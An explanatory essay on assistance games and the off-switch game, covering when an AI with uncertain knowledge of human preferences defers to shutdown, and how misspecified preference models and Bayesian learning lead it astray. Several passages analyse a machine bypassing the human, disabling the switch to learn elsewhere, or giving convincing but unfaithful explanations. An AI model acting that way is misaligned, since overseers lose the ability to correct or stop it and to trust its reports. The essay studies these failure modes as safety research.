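# When an AI's Candidate Models of Human Preferences Are All Wrong

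## How uncertainty about preferences gives a machine a reason to defer

Engineers usually give a machine a fixed goal, which it pursues as written, mistakes included. The machine then also has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve the goal if it is switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularized a line about this, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In one family of AI safety proposals, the machine instead works for a human whose preferences it doesn't know and has to learn. This gives it a reason to ask her questions, and even to let her switch it off.

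The argument that uncertainty about a human's preferences gives a machine a reason to defer is mathematical, and it is correct under its assumptions. One assumption that is easy to miss is that the human's true preferences are among the possibilities the machine considers.

### The vocabulary, with some tomatoes

Suppose a machine does the weekly shopping for a woman called Maria. Her *objective* (also called a reward function or utility function) is a rule that assigns each outcome a number representing how much she values it. The machine does not know Maria's objective but has two candidates, which make up its *hypothesis space*: she wants to spend as little as possible, or she wants whatever tastes best. Each candidate comes with a model of how Maria would behave if it were true, which lets the machine use her behaviour as evidence for or against it.

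Before it has watched Maria do anything, the machine gives each candidate a probability of one half. That is its *prior*. Then Maria picks the dearer tomatoes. Suppose a thrifty Maria would do so one time in ten, and a Maria who cares about taste eight times in ten. Bayes's rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observation and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

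$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.89$$

The machine now puts 89% on taste and 11% on thrift. This updated distribution is the *posterior*.

But suppose Maria cares about neither and buys from farms near her home, which happen to charge more. No number of shopping trips will lead the machine to this explanation, because Bayes's rule only moves probability among the candidates already on the list. A hypothesis space is *realizable* if it contains the truth and *misspecified* if, as here, it does not. The machine was uncertain all along about which of its two candidates was right, but it gave no probability to both being wrong.

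### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), written at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the idea of a machine that serves unknown preferences its standard form, which researchers now call an *assistance game*. A human and a machine act in a shared world and receive the same payoff, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the machine (the R is for robot), and $\theta$ is a parameter that fixes the human's objective. At the start, $\theta$ is drawn from a set $\Theta$ according to a probability distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result.

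In the terms above, $\Theta$ is the hypothesis space and the known distribution is the prior. Because the true $\theta$ is drawn from $\Theta$, every assistance game is realizable by definition.

The shared payoff gives the machine a motive to learn and the human a motive to teach, without anyone programming in either. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.52 and she is working alone, she would make two paperclips, for a payoff of 1.04. A machine that infers from this that she prefers paperclips will make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a machine that infers that she values the two about equally will make 50 of each, worth 50.

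Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the players can play optimally even if the machine stores only the current state and its posterior over $\theta$. This makes the problem far easier to solve, but it also means that any information the machine keeps about the human has to be expressed as a distribution over $\Theta$.

### The off-switch game

The same four researchers then asked whether such a machine would let the human turn it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to a single decision about one possible action, worth $U$ to the human. Only she knows $U$. The machine moves first and has three options. It can *bypass* the human by acting at once, which gives her no chance to stop it. It can *defer* by proposing the action and waiting while she either allows it or switches the machine off. Or it can switch itself off. Shutdown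 has a value of zero.

| Machine's move | Payoff if she would allow the action | Payoff if she would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act | $U$ | $U$ |
| Defer | $U$ | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Write $\pi(U)$ for the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. The machine's incentive to defer is the expected value of deferring minus that of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\, 0\}$$

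The expectations are taken over the machine's own beliefs about $U$. A machine that maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average of the payoffs) defers when $\Delta$ is positive.

Suppose the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when $U$ is zero or more. Deferring then yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and zero otherwise, or $\max(U, 0)$, which is always at least as large as both $U$ and zero. Averaging preserves both inequalities, so the expected value of deferring is at least $E[U]$ and at least zero, and $\Delta$ cannot be negative.

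Let $G$ be the expected gain from good outcomes, meaning the probability that $U$ is positive times its average size when it is, and let $L$ be the expected loss from bad outcomes, counted as a positive number. Deferring is better than acting by $L$, because the human blocks the losses, and better than shutdown by $G$, because she lets the gains through. The incentive to defer, $\Delta$, is therefore the smaller of $G$ and $L$, and it is strictly positive whenever the machine gives some probability to both positive and negative values of $U$.

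This argument depends on her decision carrying information about $U$. If the switch tripped at random, deferring would be worth some fraction of $E[U]$, and the machine could always do at least as well by choosing for itself. The reasoning parallels the classic theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice.

Russell, one of the four, later illustrated the result with a hotel booking, and the philosopher Neth (2025) works through the numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with all values in between equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average, which is better than doing nothing. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and a booking she approves is worth 30 on average, so deferring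 is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The difference of 8 is $L$, the 40% chance of a bad booking times its average loss of 20.

If Rob is more confident, with values running from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5. Rob still asks, but he gains only half a point by doing so.

### When the human makes mistakes

A half-point incentive would not matter if people never erred. To see what happens when they do, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the human a softer rule:

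$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

A *noisily rational* human mostly gets big decisions right but often gets small ones wrong. The number $\beta$ sets how erratic she is. At $\beta = 10$, she wrongly blocks an action worth 30 about 5% of the time, and one worth 5 about 38% of the time. She becomes perfectly rational as $\beta$ approaches zero, and approaches choosing at random, with equal odds, as $\beta$ grows without limit.

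If the machine's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive splits into two parts:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, \Pr(C)$$

The first term is the benefit of asking. It multiplies the machine's uncertainty by $E[\pi'(U)]$, the average rate at which her willingness to allow the action rises with its value. The second term is the expected loss from being overruled. $C$ is the event that she overrules what the machine would have done by itself, and $|\mu|$ is what the machine expects to lose when that happens if her choice has nothing to do with $U$. The slope of the curve above is never more than $1/(4\beta)$, so a confident machine (small $\sigma^2$) facing an erratic human (large $\beta$) gains almost nothing by asking. The loss does not shrink with the benefit, because $\Pr(C)$ approaches one half as her choice approaches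 a coin flip, and the machine then expects to lose about $|\mu|/2$ by asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want an off switch within the toddler's reach, because the car has good information about what it should do and the toddler has none.

The trade-off does not depend on bell curves. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of deferring for any belief and any pattern of human error. The simplest case is a single *human error rate* $\varepsilon$, the probability that her decision goes against her own preferences, whatever the stakes. Deferring is then worth $(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon L$, while acting is worth $G - L$. If the machine leans towards acting, it defers only as long as

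$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{G + L}$$

In words, the human may err no more often than the share of the total stakes that lies on the losing side.

| Rob's belief about the booking | Act | Defer, if Alice never errs | $\Delta$ | Error rate at which $\Delta$ reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | about 1.2% |

When Rob is unsure, he will keep asking Alice even if she gets nearly a third of her decisions wrong, but when he is confident, he stops once she errs slightly more than one time in a hundred, the figure Neth reports. Neth adds that the errors need not be Alice's fault, since Rob may mishear her or suspect that she is deceiving herself. For any error rate above zero, Rob will act without asking if he is confident enough.

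One reply is that Rob is then right not to ask, just as the car is right to ignore the toddler. Neth accepts this for a machine with a sensible prior. But the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers who could not write down the correct objective would still be safe, because the machine would defer. If people make mistakes, whether the machine defers depends on its prior over objectives, and Neth sees no reason to think a correct prior is easier to write down than a correct objective. This seems right, and it means that the original difficulty has moved to specifying the prior and is no smaller there.

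Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested what happens when designers make the machine more uncertain, using a version of the game where it receives a noisy estimate of the customer's preferences. Extra uncertainty strengthened the machine's incentive to defer. However, the machine produced the most value on average when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Past that point, more deference meant less value, and the loss was steeper when the machine had four or eight possible actions instead of one.

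Real people may not err in the way the formula describes. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared several models of human behaviour, including an approximation of noisy rationality, with the recorded moves of five people building houses in the video game Minecraft. Each model was scored by cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the moves people actually made. The noisily rational model scored about 12, while a model trained to imitate the recordings scored about 2. The noisily rational model also built much faster than any of the five people. Although this evidence comes from only five people playing one game, a machine that assumed the formula was accurate would have misjudged all of them.

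### What the theorem needs

The result that a machine never loses by deferring to a rational human rests on several conditions.

1. The machine's beliefs are correct. In the game, nature draws $U$ from the very distribution that the machine believes in. The inequality $\Delta \ge 0$ is sturdier than this, since it holds for any belief about $U$ as long as the machine takes the human to be rational. What a wrong belief can destroy is the margin. If every candidate objective approves of the action, then $L$ is zero, the machine is indifferent between asking and acting, and the slightest cost or the slightest doubt about the human tips it towards acting. Ryan Carey published counterexamples built on wrong beliefs in 2018.
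2. The human knows what the action is worth to her and decides accordingly. Some critics think this grants too much from the start. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there is no true utility function for the machine to be uncertain about.
3. Shutdown has a known value. Calling it zero is only a convention, because what counts is the difference between acting and stopping. But the machine has to measure that difference from the right place. Switching off a car in its garage is not the same as switching it off in the fast lane.
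4. The machine maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule. Neth points out that agents which give extra weight to bad outcomes, or which do not hold precise probabilities, sometimes prefer not to learn.

The game also has a single round, and the machine loses nothing by asking. The human's decision is the machine's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a machine with another source might disable the switch, learn about $U$ from that source, and then decide without the human. They left to future work two problems that bear directly on a wrong hypothesis space. One is how model misspecification affects the incentive to defer, and the other is how to design a machine whose behaviour is robust to a class of human policies instead of tuned to one.

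### Where the research stands

Later work has loosened some of these conditions. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the machine each see only part of the situation, and the machine may not always defer even if the human is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, the machine can see which version of an operating system a file-deleting program suits, but only the human knows which version she runs. A machine that always asks before running the program earns 1 on average, while one that sometimes runs it without asking earns 1.75. Giving the human more information can even make the best strategy less deferential.

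For years, the examples had about ten candidate objectives at most. Laidlaw and colleagues then built a Minecraft assistant that has to infer from the player's moves which of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses she is building. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for the human expert.

Theory has also advanced, partly by finding limits. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first efficient methods with a performance guarantee for a human and a machine learning to cooperate over many rounds. These guarantee about 63% of the best achievable payoff, and the paper proves that no efficient method can guarantee more unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance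 in One Round*, studied a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes and interprets each of her moves as if she were working alone. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing she can do with the blocks will stop it from building that shape, even though the right one is among its hypotheses. Their remedy is a robot that interprets her moves as deliberate hints, and they proved that, for a certain class of games, such a robot learns what the person wants in one step.

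*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also applies the framework to an assistant built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The assistant asks a question only when the expected improvement in its help outweighs the bother to the user. On a test of household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Its hypothesis space is a short list of guesses at what the user means, which a language model writes and revises as the conversation goes on. The method does not guarantee that the list includes the user's actual intention, and the assistant decides whether a question is worth asking by predicting how users with the listed intentions would answer.

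## How the true preferences come to be left out

Maria's shopping assistant went wrong because its list of objectives had no entry for local farms. But a list can fail even if it includes the right objective, because each of the machine's hypotheses combines an objective with a model of how someone with that objective behaves and assumptions about the person's options and the world she was acting in. If any of these is wrong, the hypothesis is false.

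### A feature is missing

In the simplest case, the objective leaves out something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such an omission becomes disastrous. In their model, a state of the world $s$ is a list of $L$ attributes, and the human's utility $U$ rises with every one of them. Limited resources are represented by a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so past some point the machine can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The machine maximizes a proxy objective that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes.

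The paper's example is a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible utility is 20, with 5 of each. But the designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If no attribute can fall below zero, maximising the proxy brings those two to about 7.1 each and the other two to zero, for a total utility of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

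The paper's first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy. This would increase the proxy's value, so the process would not have settled.

Ending at the floor may be tolerable if the floor is high. The second theorem concerns the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as some level $u$:

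$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

This set is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$ if and only if every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than $L$ attributes has the following property. For every $u$ and every attribute $k$ that the proxy omits, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to $u$ or lower if the floor $b_k$ is low enough. Since $u$ can be any number, the loss has no limit.

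Compactness here means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Given some technical conditions, compactness holds if each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility than the last, with the gain shrinking towards zero. Without these diminishing returns, the theorem can fail. Suppose utility is the sum of two attributes, and that sum can't exceed 10. A machine that keeps trading the second attribute for the first, one for one, never lowers utility.

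Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine has one fixed objective, but uncertainty wouldn't protect it if all its candidate objectives omitted the same attributes. Any weighted average of those candidates would also omit them and still rise with each of the others, so the theorem would apply to it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the human can gain steadily if she replaces the proxy at regular intervals, always choosing the attributes that matter most to her at the time, and if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough. But this requires the machine to let her intervene, which the uncertainty was meant to make it do.

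Small omissions can do much less harm. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) studies a pretrained system that works out its task from rewards, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the expected value of the true reward always stays within a fixed amount of such a sum, the performance guarantee still holds with an added error term. The system has to allow for that amount in its estimates, so someone needs a rough idea of how much is missing.

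An objective can also include a feature that it shouldn't. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the real goal gives a large reward $M$ but commits the machine to a very long stretch in a state with little reward. If the designers also give a reward of $M/20$ for being in an intermediate state on the way to the goal, the machine's best policy under its own objective is to stay in that intermediate state forever.

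### The model of the human is wrong

Even if the list contains the right objective, the machine has to infer what a person wants from what she does, a problem known as inverse reinforcement learning. It could assume nothing about how she makes decisions and learn that as well, which might seem the safest approach.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot determine both what a person wants and how they turn those wants into actions. It models a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. So even perfect knowledge of what someone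 would do in every situation rules out no reward function.

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found that three absurd explanations come out about as short as any explanation can be. Applied to Maria, they are:

- Maria wants nothing, and her planner simply produces the purchases she makes.
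- Maria is perfectly rational, and all she values is making exactly those purchases.
- Maria always does the worst thing by her own lights, and she hates making exactly those purchases.

Each of the absurd explanations adds very little to a bare description of the person's behaviour, which every explanation has to contain in some form. A sensible explanation also has a mirror image, with the signs of both planner and reward reversed, that is about as short. The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify how large her biases are. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but this remains a conjecture, and the whole result assumes a reasonable programming language. They conclude that a machine needs *normative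 assumptions*, which are beliefs about what counts as roughly rational that no observation can supply.

A machine that considers every possible planner, meaning every way a person might turn preferences into actions, never excludes the truth but also never learns what the person wants. Designers can make learning possible by assuming a single planner, but then the machine's hypotheses are all false if the person doesn't work that way. As a middle course, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known and training a model to infer reward from behaviour. This puts the normative assumption in the labels, and the method depends on people behaving in new tasks much as they did in the labelled ones.

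For the three planners that researchers use most, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inferred objective is wrong too. They used two standards for a correct objective. The first requires it to have the same best policies as the true objective, and the second, which is stricter, requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The third planner in the table, *maximum causal entropy*, describes a person who maximises her reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

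| Planner the machine assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if she might take every action and is likeliest to take the best ones | Only a wrong value for how erratic she is |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on unpredictability |

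Noisy rationality is the safest of the three, but none of them is robust to a mistake about her discount rate (how much less she values a reward for coming later) or the dynamics of her environment. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would still give a nearly correct objective, but left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two objectives on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies, 1 means the opposite ranking, and almost all pairs of objectives lie close to 0.5. If the assumed discount rate or dynamics are wrong by any amount, however small, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible.

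Their explanation can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a woman can go straight to her destination, which is worth 0, or take a two-step detour. Under objective A, the first step of the detour is worth 1 and the second is worth 0. Under objective B, the first step is worth 901 and the second is worth −1,000. If she weights each step at 0.90 of the one before, the detour is worth 901 − 900 = 1 under B, the same as under A. If she weights it at 0.91, the detour is worth 901 − 910 = −9 under B, so she goes straight. Now suppose B is her true objective and 0.91 her true rate, but the machine assumes 0.90. When she goes straight, the machine counts this as evidence against B, because it calculates that she should have taken the detour. Bringing the two rates closer together doesn't help, because larger rewards and penalties restore the difference in the detour's value.

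Few people have preferences built from enormous rewards and penalties that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single awkward pair of objectives is enough for a model to fail. They suggest restricting the set of objectives to remove such pairs, but note that the restricted set must still contain the true objective. A restriction that protects the machine from errors about behaviour can therefore exclude the person's true preferences.

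Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They begin with a negative result of their own. When actions vary continuously, then for any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of the human, there is a possible human who differs from the model as little as one likes and yet leads the machine to a very wrong objective. To construct her, they change her behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data and almost nowhere else. Real people are unlikely to be wrong in such a targeted way, so Hong and colleagues looked for a condition that rules it out. With $\theta^*$ for her true objective, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred one, $\pi^*$ for her real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ for the machine's model of it, they proved that

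$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model predicts her actions, averaged over the situations she gets into. Halving it halves the bound on the error. The condition is *strong log-concavity*, and $c$ measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, it means that if an action becomes less likely as some part of her objective grows, it cannot become more likely again as that part grows further. If making chocolate more rewarding turns her away from vanilla, making chocolate even more rewarding won't turn her back. Small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the objective in simulated grid worlds and a lunar landing game, with artificial biases and with one taken from real players.

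Skalse and Abate object to how this result measures error. Multiplying an objective by ten changes its parameters greatly but leaves every preference the same, while two tiny objectives with opposite signs have nearly the same parameters but give opposite preferences. They also note that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting objective, which real problems seldom have, and do not establish how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails. The two groups differ partly because Skalse and Abate ask what can go wrong, while Hong and colleagues ask what usually does. For everyday errors, Hong and colleagues' result looks more realistic. It is a weak safety guarantee, however, because the condition applies to the person's real behaviour as well as to the model, and a designer who knew enough about that behaviour to check the condition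 would have little need for the theorem.

Recent results mostly find milder damage under narrower assumptions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the shortfall from the error listed as harmless in the table above, a wrong value for how erratic she is. The shortfall grows only with the square of the mismatch, so a 10% error causes a shortfall of at most a hundredth of some constant, and a 20% error at most four hundredths. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with wrong dynamics, for which Skalse and Abate could offer no useful guarantee, and finds a bias that shrinks with the square root of the machine's error about hidden states. Cutting that error to a quarter halves the bias. The results probably differ because this machine learns from people's comparisons of whole sequences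 of events, so it doesn't have to work backwards through anybody's planning.

A wrong model of a person doesn't always cause a visible failure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the method still returns a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's own.

### The machine misjudges her options

A person's choice shows only what they prefer among the options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack with more peanuts on the shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

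If she picks something the robot thought impossible, the robot can tell that its assumptions are wrong. Freedman and colleagues set those cases aside and sorted the rest into five classes, according to whether the best option was available to her and how the robot's list of options differed from the real one. They simulated each class 24 times in small grid worlds with patches of lava, where reaching the goal is worth 2. *Regret* is how much worse the robot does than one that knows her real options, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

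| Class | Was the best option open to her? | The robot's list of her options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds some she lacked | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds some she lacked | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes about her options did not matter. The average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. These happen when the option she chose is the worst on the robot's list. In one case she had only two paths, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained her path and several shorter ones with less lava, so the robot inferred that she preferred long paths through lava.

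The figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other because, when she would choose the same thing from either of two sets of options, swapping her real set with the robot's assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues proved that if both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. They suggest giving the robot a generous list of options, because that makes the helpful class A2 more common and B3 rarer.

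These were toy worlds with randomly drawn options, but a more natural error also did harm. When the simulated human considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might on hearing the word "goal", the regret was 0.67. The robot's prior included the true objective in every one of these experiments, but this did not prevent the robot from moving towards the opposite of that objective.

### No single objective fits

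In the cases so far, a correct objective existed but was left out. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a situation in which no objective is correct under both the human's and the robot's models of the world. A supervisor wants a robot to end up in a safe state. The robot can press one of two switches, and she is mistaken about which switch leads where. A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy she expects it to produce would do what she wants in her model of the world. It is *misspecified* if some policy that is optimal for it in the robot's model does not do what she wants. The paper proves that in some cases every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. In the example, any reward function she would approve of has to favour the switch she believes is safe, and that switch leads to the unsafe state.

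The example depends on the robot being unable to act once it reaches an end state. Because rewards attach to actions, a reward function can only favour one switch or the other. A reward for arriving in the safe state would still have worked despite her confusion. The result is therefore narrower than it sounds, and it is a good argument for stating objectives in terms of outcomes. That isn't always possible because, as Mechergui and Sreedharan observe, people leave out states that they wrongly think impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table. They recommend that the machine try to recover what she expected to happen, because her expectations still apply in the real world even when her reward function does not.

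If Berlin was right that some human values have no common measure, there is also no correct objective to find. A content moderator, for example, has to balance free expression against users' safety. The standard technical reply is to keep the values separate and discard only options that are worse on every count. *The Specification Trap* argues that this only postpones the problem, because several options will usually remain, and the system must still weigh the values against each other, pick arbitrarily, or ask a human every time.

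Asking every time is roughly what a machine in an assistance game should do, so this objection is weaker against a deferential machine than an autonomous one. But a machine with a list of utility functions will misread the answers. When a person can't compare two options, she will hesitate or choose differently on different days, and a noisily rational model treats this as evidence that the options are nearly equal in value to her. It therefore predicts that a small bonus on one side would decide her choice, which is wrong if the options are truly incomparable. Philosophers still dispute whether any human values are like this.

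### Truths without weight and truths without words

In any of these cases, the machine may be able to describe the true preferences but give them no weight, or it may be unable to describe them.

Suppose that Maria's receipts record where each tomato was grown. The machine could then express the hypothesis "she prefers local produce", which is missing only because nobody gave it any prior probability. No amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero, but even a tiny prior would be enough. If the hypothesis starts at one in a million, and what Maria buys on each trip is eight times more likely under it than under the best rival, it is ahead by about two to one after seven trips.

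Now suppose the receipts record only the price and a rating for taste. Write $\phi(s)$ for the machine's description of an outcome $s$, so that every objective it can consider is a function of $\phi(s)$. If two outcomes have the same description but she values them differently, no such function can be right about both. For example, two tomatoes might have the same price and rating, but she prefers the one that was grown locally. Even if the machine considered every possible function of price and taste, her true preferences would not be among them, and no choice of prior would help.

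Most mistakes about human behaviour come from leaving out hypotheses that the designer could have included. A designer worried about the discount rate can add 0.91 to the list, and one worried about unnoticed peanuts can add the hypothesis that the person didn't see them. Other preferences are left out because the model can't express them. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the proxy can't refer to the missing attributes at all, and a robot arm has the same problem when its model lacks a feature its user cares about. Incommensurable values are inexpressible in a stronger sense, because adding features doesn't help when a person's values don't reduce to one number.

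Research on misspecification has focused on cases where the machine can represent the true objective. Skalse and Abate assume that the true objective is among those the machine considers. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows for an expert whose behaviour the learner cannot reproduce, but it also assumes that the expert's reward function is in the class the learner considers. Guarantees that rely on this assumption don't cover cases where the machine cannot represent the true objective.

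An assistant that writes its hypotheses in English, like the language-model assistant that asks clarifying questions, has a far larger vocabulary than a list of prices and ratings, so most of the possibilities it omits will be ones it could have written down. But *The Specification Trap* argues that a vocabulary can become inadequate over time. Its example is a system that learns to be "transparent" when this means explaining itself clearly, and later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. English can express the difference between a clear explanation and a faithful one, but ratings that people gave before anyone needed to make that distinction don't show which they wanted.

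## What learning does when every hypothesis is wrong

When no hypothesis on its list explains the evidence, a machine usually becomes almost certain of one of them anyway. The statistician Robert Berk worked out which one in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966).

### The closest wrong hypothesis wins

Suppose the farms near Maria's home usually charge more, so she buys the more expensive tomatoes on 60% of her trips. Her shopping assistant still has only two hypotheses. One is that she cares about taste and buys the more expensive tomatoes 80% of the time, and the other is that she is thrifty and buys them 10% of the time.

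The machine's beliefs are easiest to follow as odds. Each time Maria buys the dearer tomatoes, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds in favour of taste by 0.8/0.1, or 8. Each time she buys the cheaper ones, it multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Ten typical trips contain six dear purchases and four cheap ones:

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.1}\right)^6 \times \left(\frac{0.2}{0.9}\right)^4 \approx 639$$

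Starting from even odds, the machine now assigns a 99.8% probability to the hypothesis that Maria cares about taste. After twenty typical trips, the odds are above 400,000 to 1.

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) sketches why this happens in general. Let $q(y)$ be the true probability of an observation $y$, and let $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$ be its probabilities under two hypotheses.

1. Each observation multiplies the odds for the first hypothesis by $p_1(y)/p_2(y)$, so it adds $\ln\,[p_1(y)/p_2(y)]$ to the logarithm of the odds.
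2. Over many observations, the average of these additions approaches its expected value. The expectation uses $q$, because the real world supplies the observations.
3. This expected value equals $D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p_2) - D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p_1)$, where

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

4. After $n$ observations, the odds are therefore roughly the prior odds multiplied by $e^{\,n\,[D_{KL}(q\|p_2)\,-\,D_{KL}(q\|p_1)]}$.

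Step 3 gives the exact definition of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the previous section. It is zero when a hypothesis predicts the observations perfectly and positive otherwise. For Maria, it is 0.105 for taste and 0.751 for thrift. The difference is 0.646 per trip, or 6.46 over ten trips, and $e^{6.46}$ is about 639, as before. Because the exponent grows in proportion to $n$, even a small advantage in fit eventually leads to near-certainty.

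Small differences in behaviour can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. The two hypotheses fit equally well if Maria buys the more expensive tomatoes on about 42% of trips. Suppose one woman buys them on 45% of trips and another on 40%. After 100 typical trips, the machine gives odds of about 50,000 to 1 that the first woman cares about taste, and about 1,200 to 1 that the second is thrifty.

Berk proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses, but the set may contain more than one, and the posterior may keep shifting among them. If Maria's habits were exactly at the balance point, the machine would put nearly all its probability on the taste hypothesis, later nearly all on the thrift hypothesis, and keep switching between them forever.

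Adding more hypotheses doesn't change this pattern. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that the posterior also concentrates around the closest hypotheses in models with infinitely many parameters. With more candidates, the closest one will usually be nearer the truth, but the posterior will concentrate on it just as strongly.

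More data reduces the influence of a poorly chosen prior, but Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that it generally can't fix a wrong model of how the data arise. When the model is wrong, the posterior's spread also isn't a reliable guide to how far off the estimate might be.

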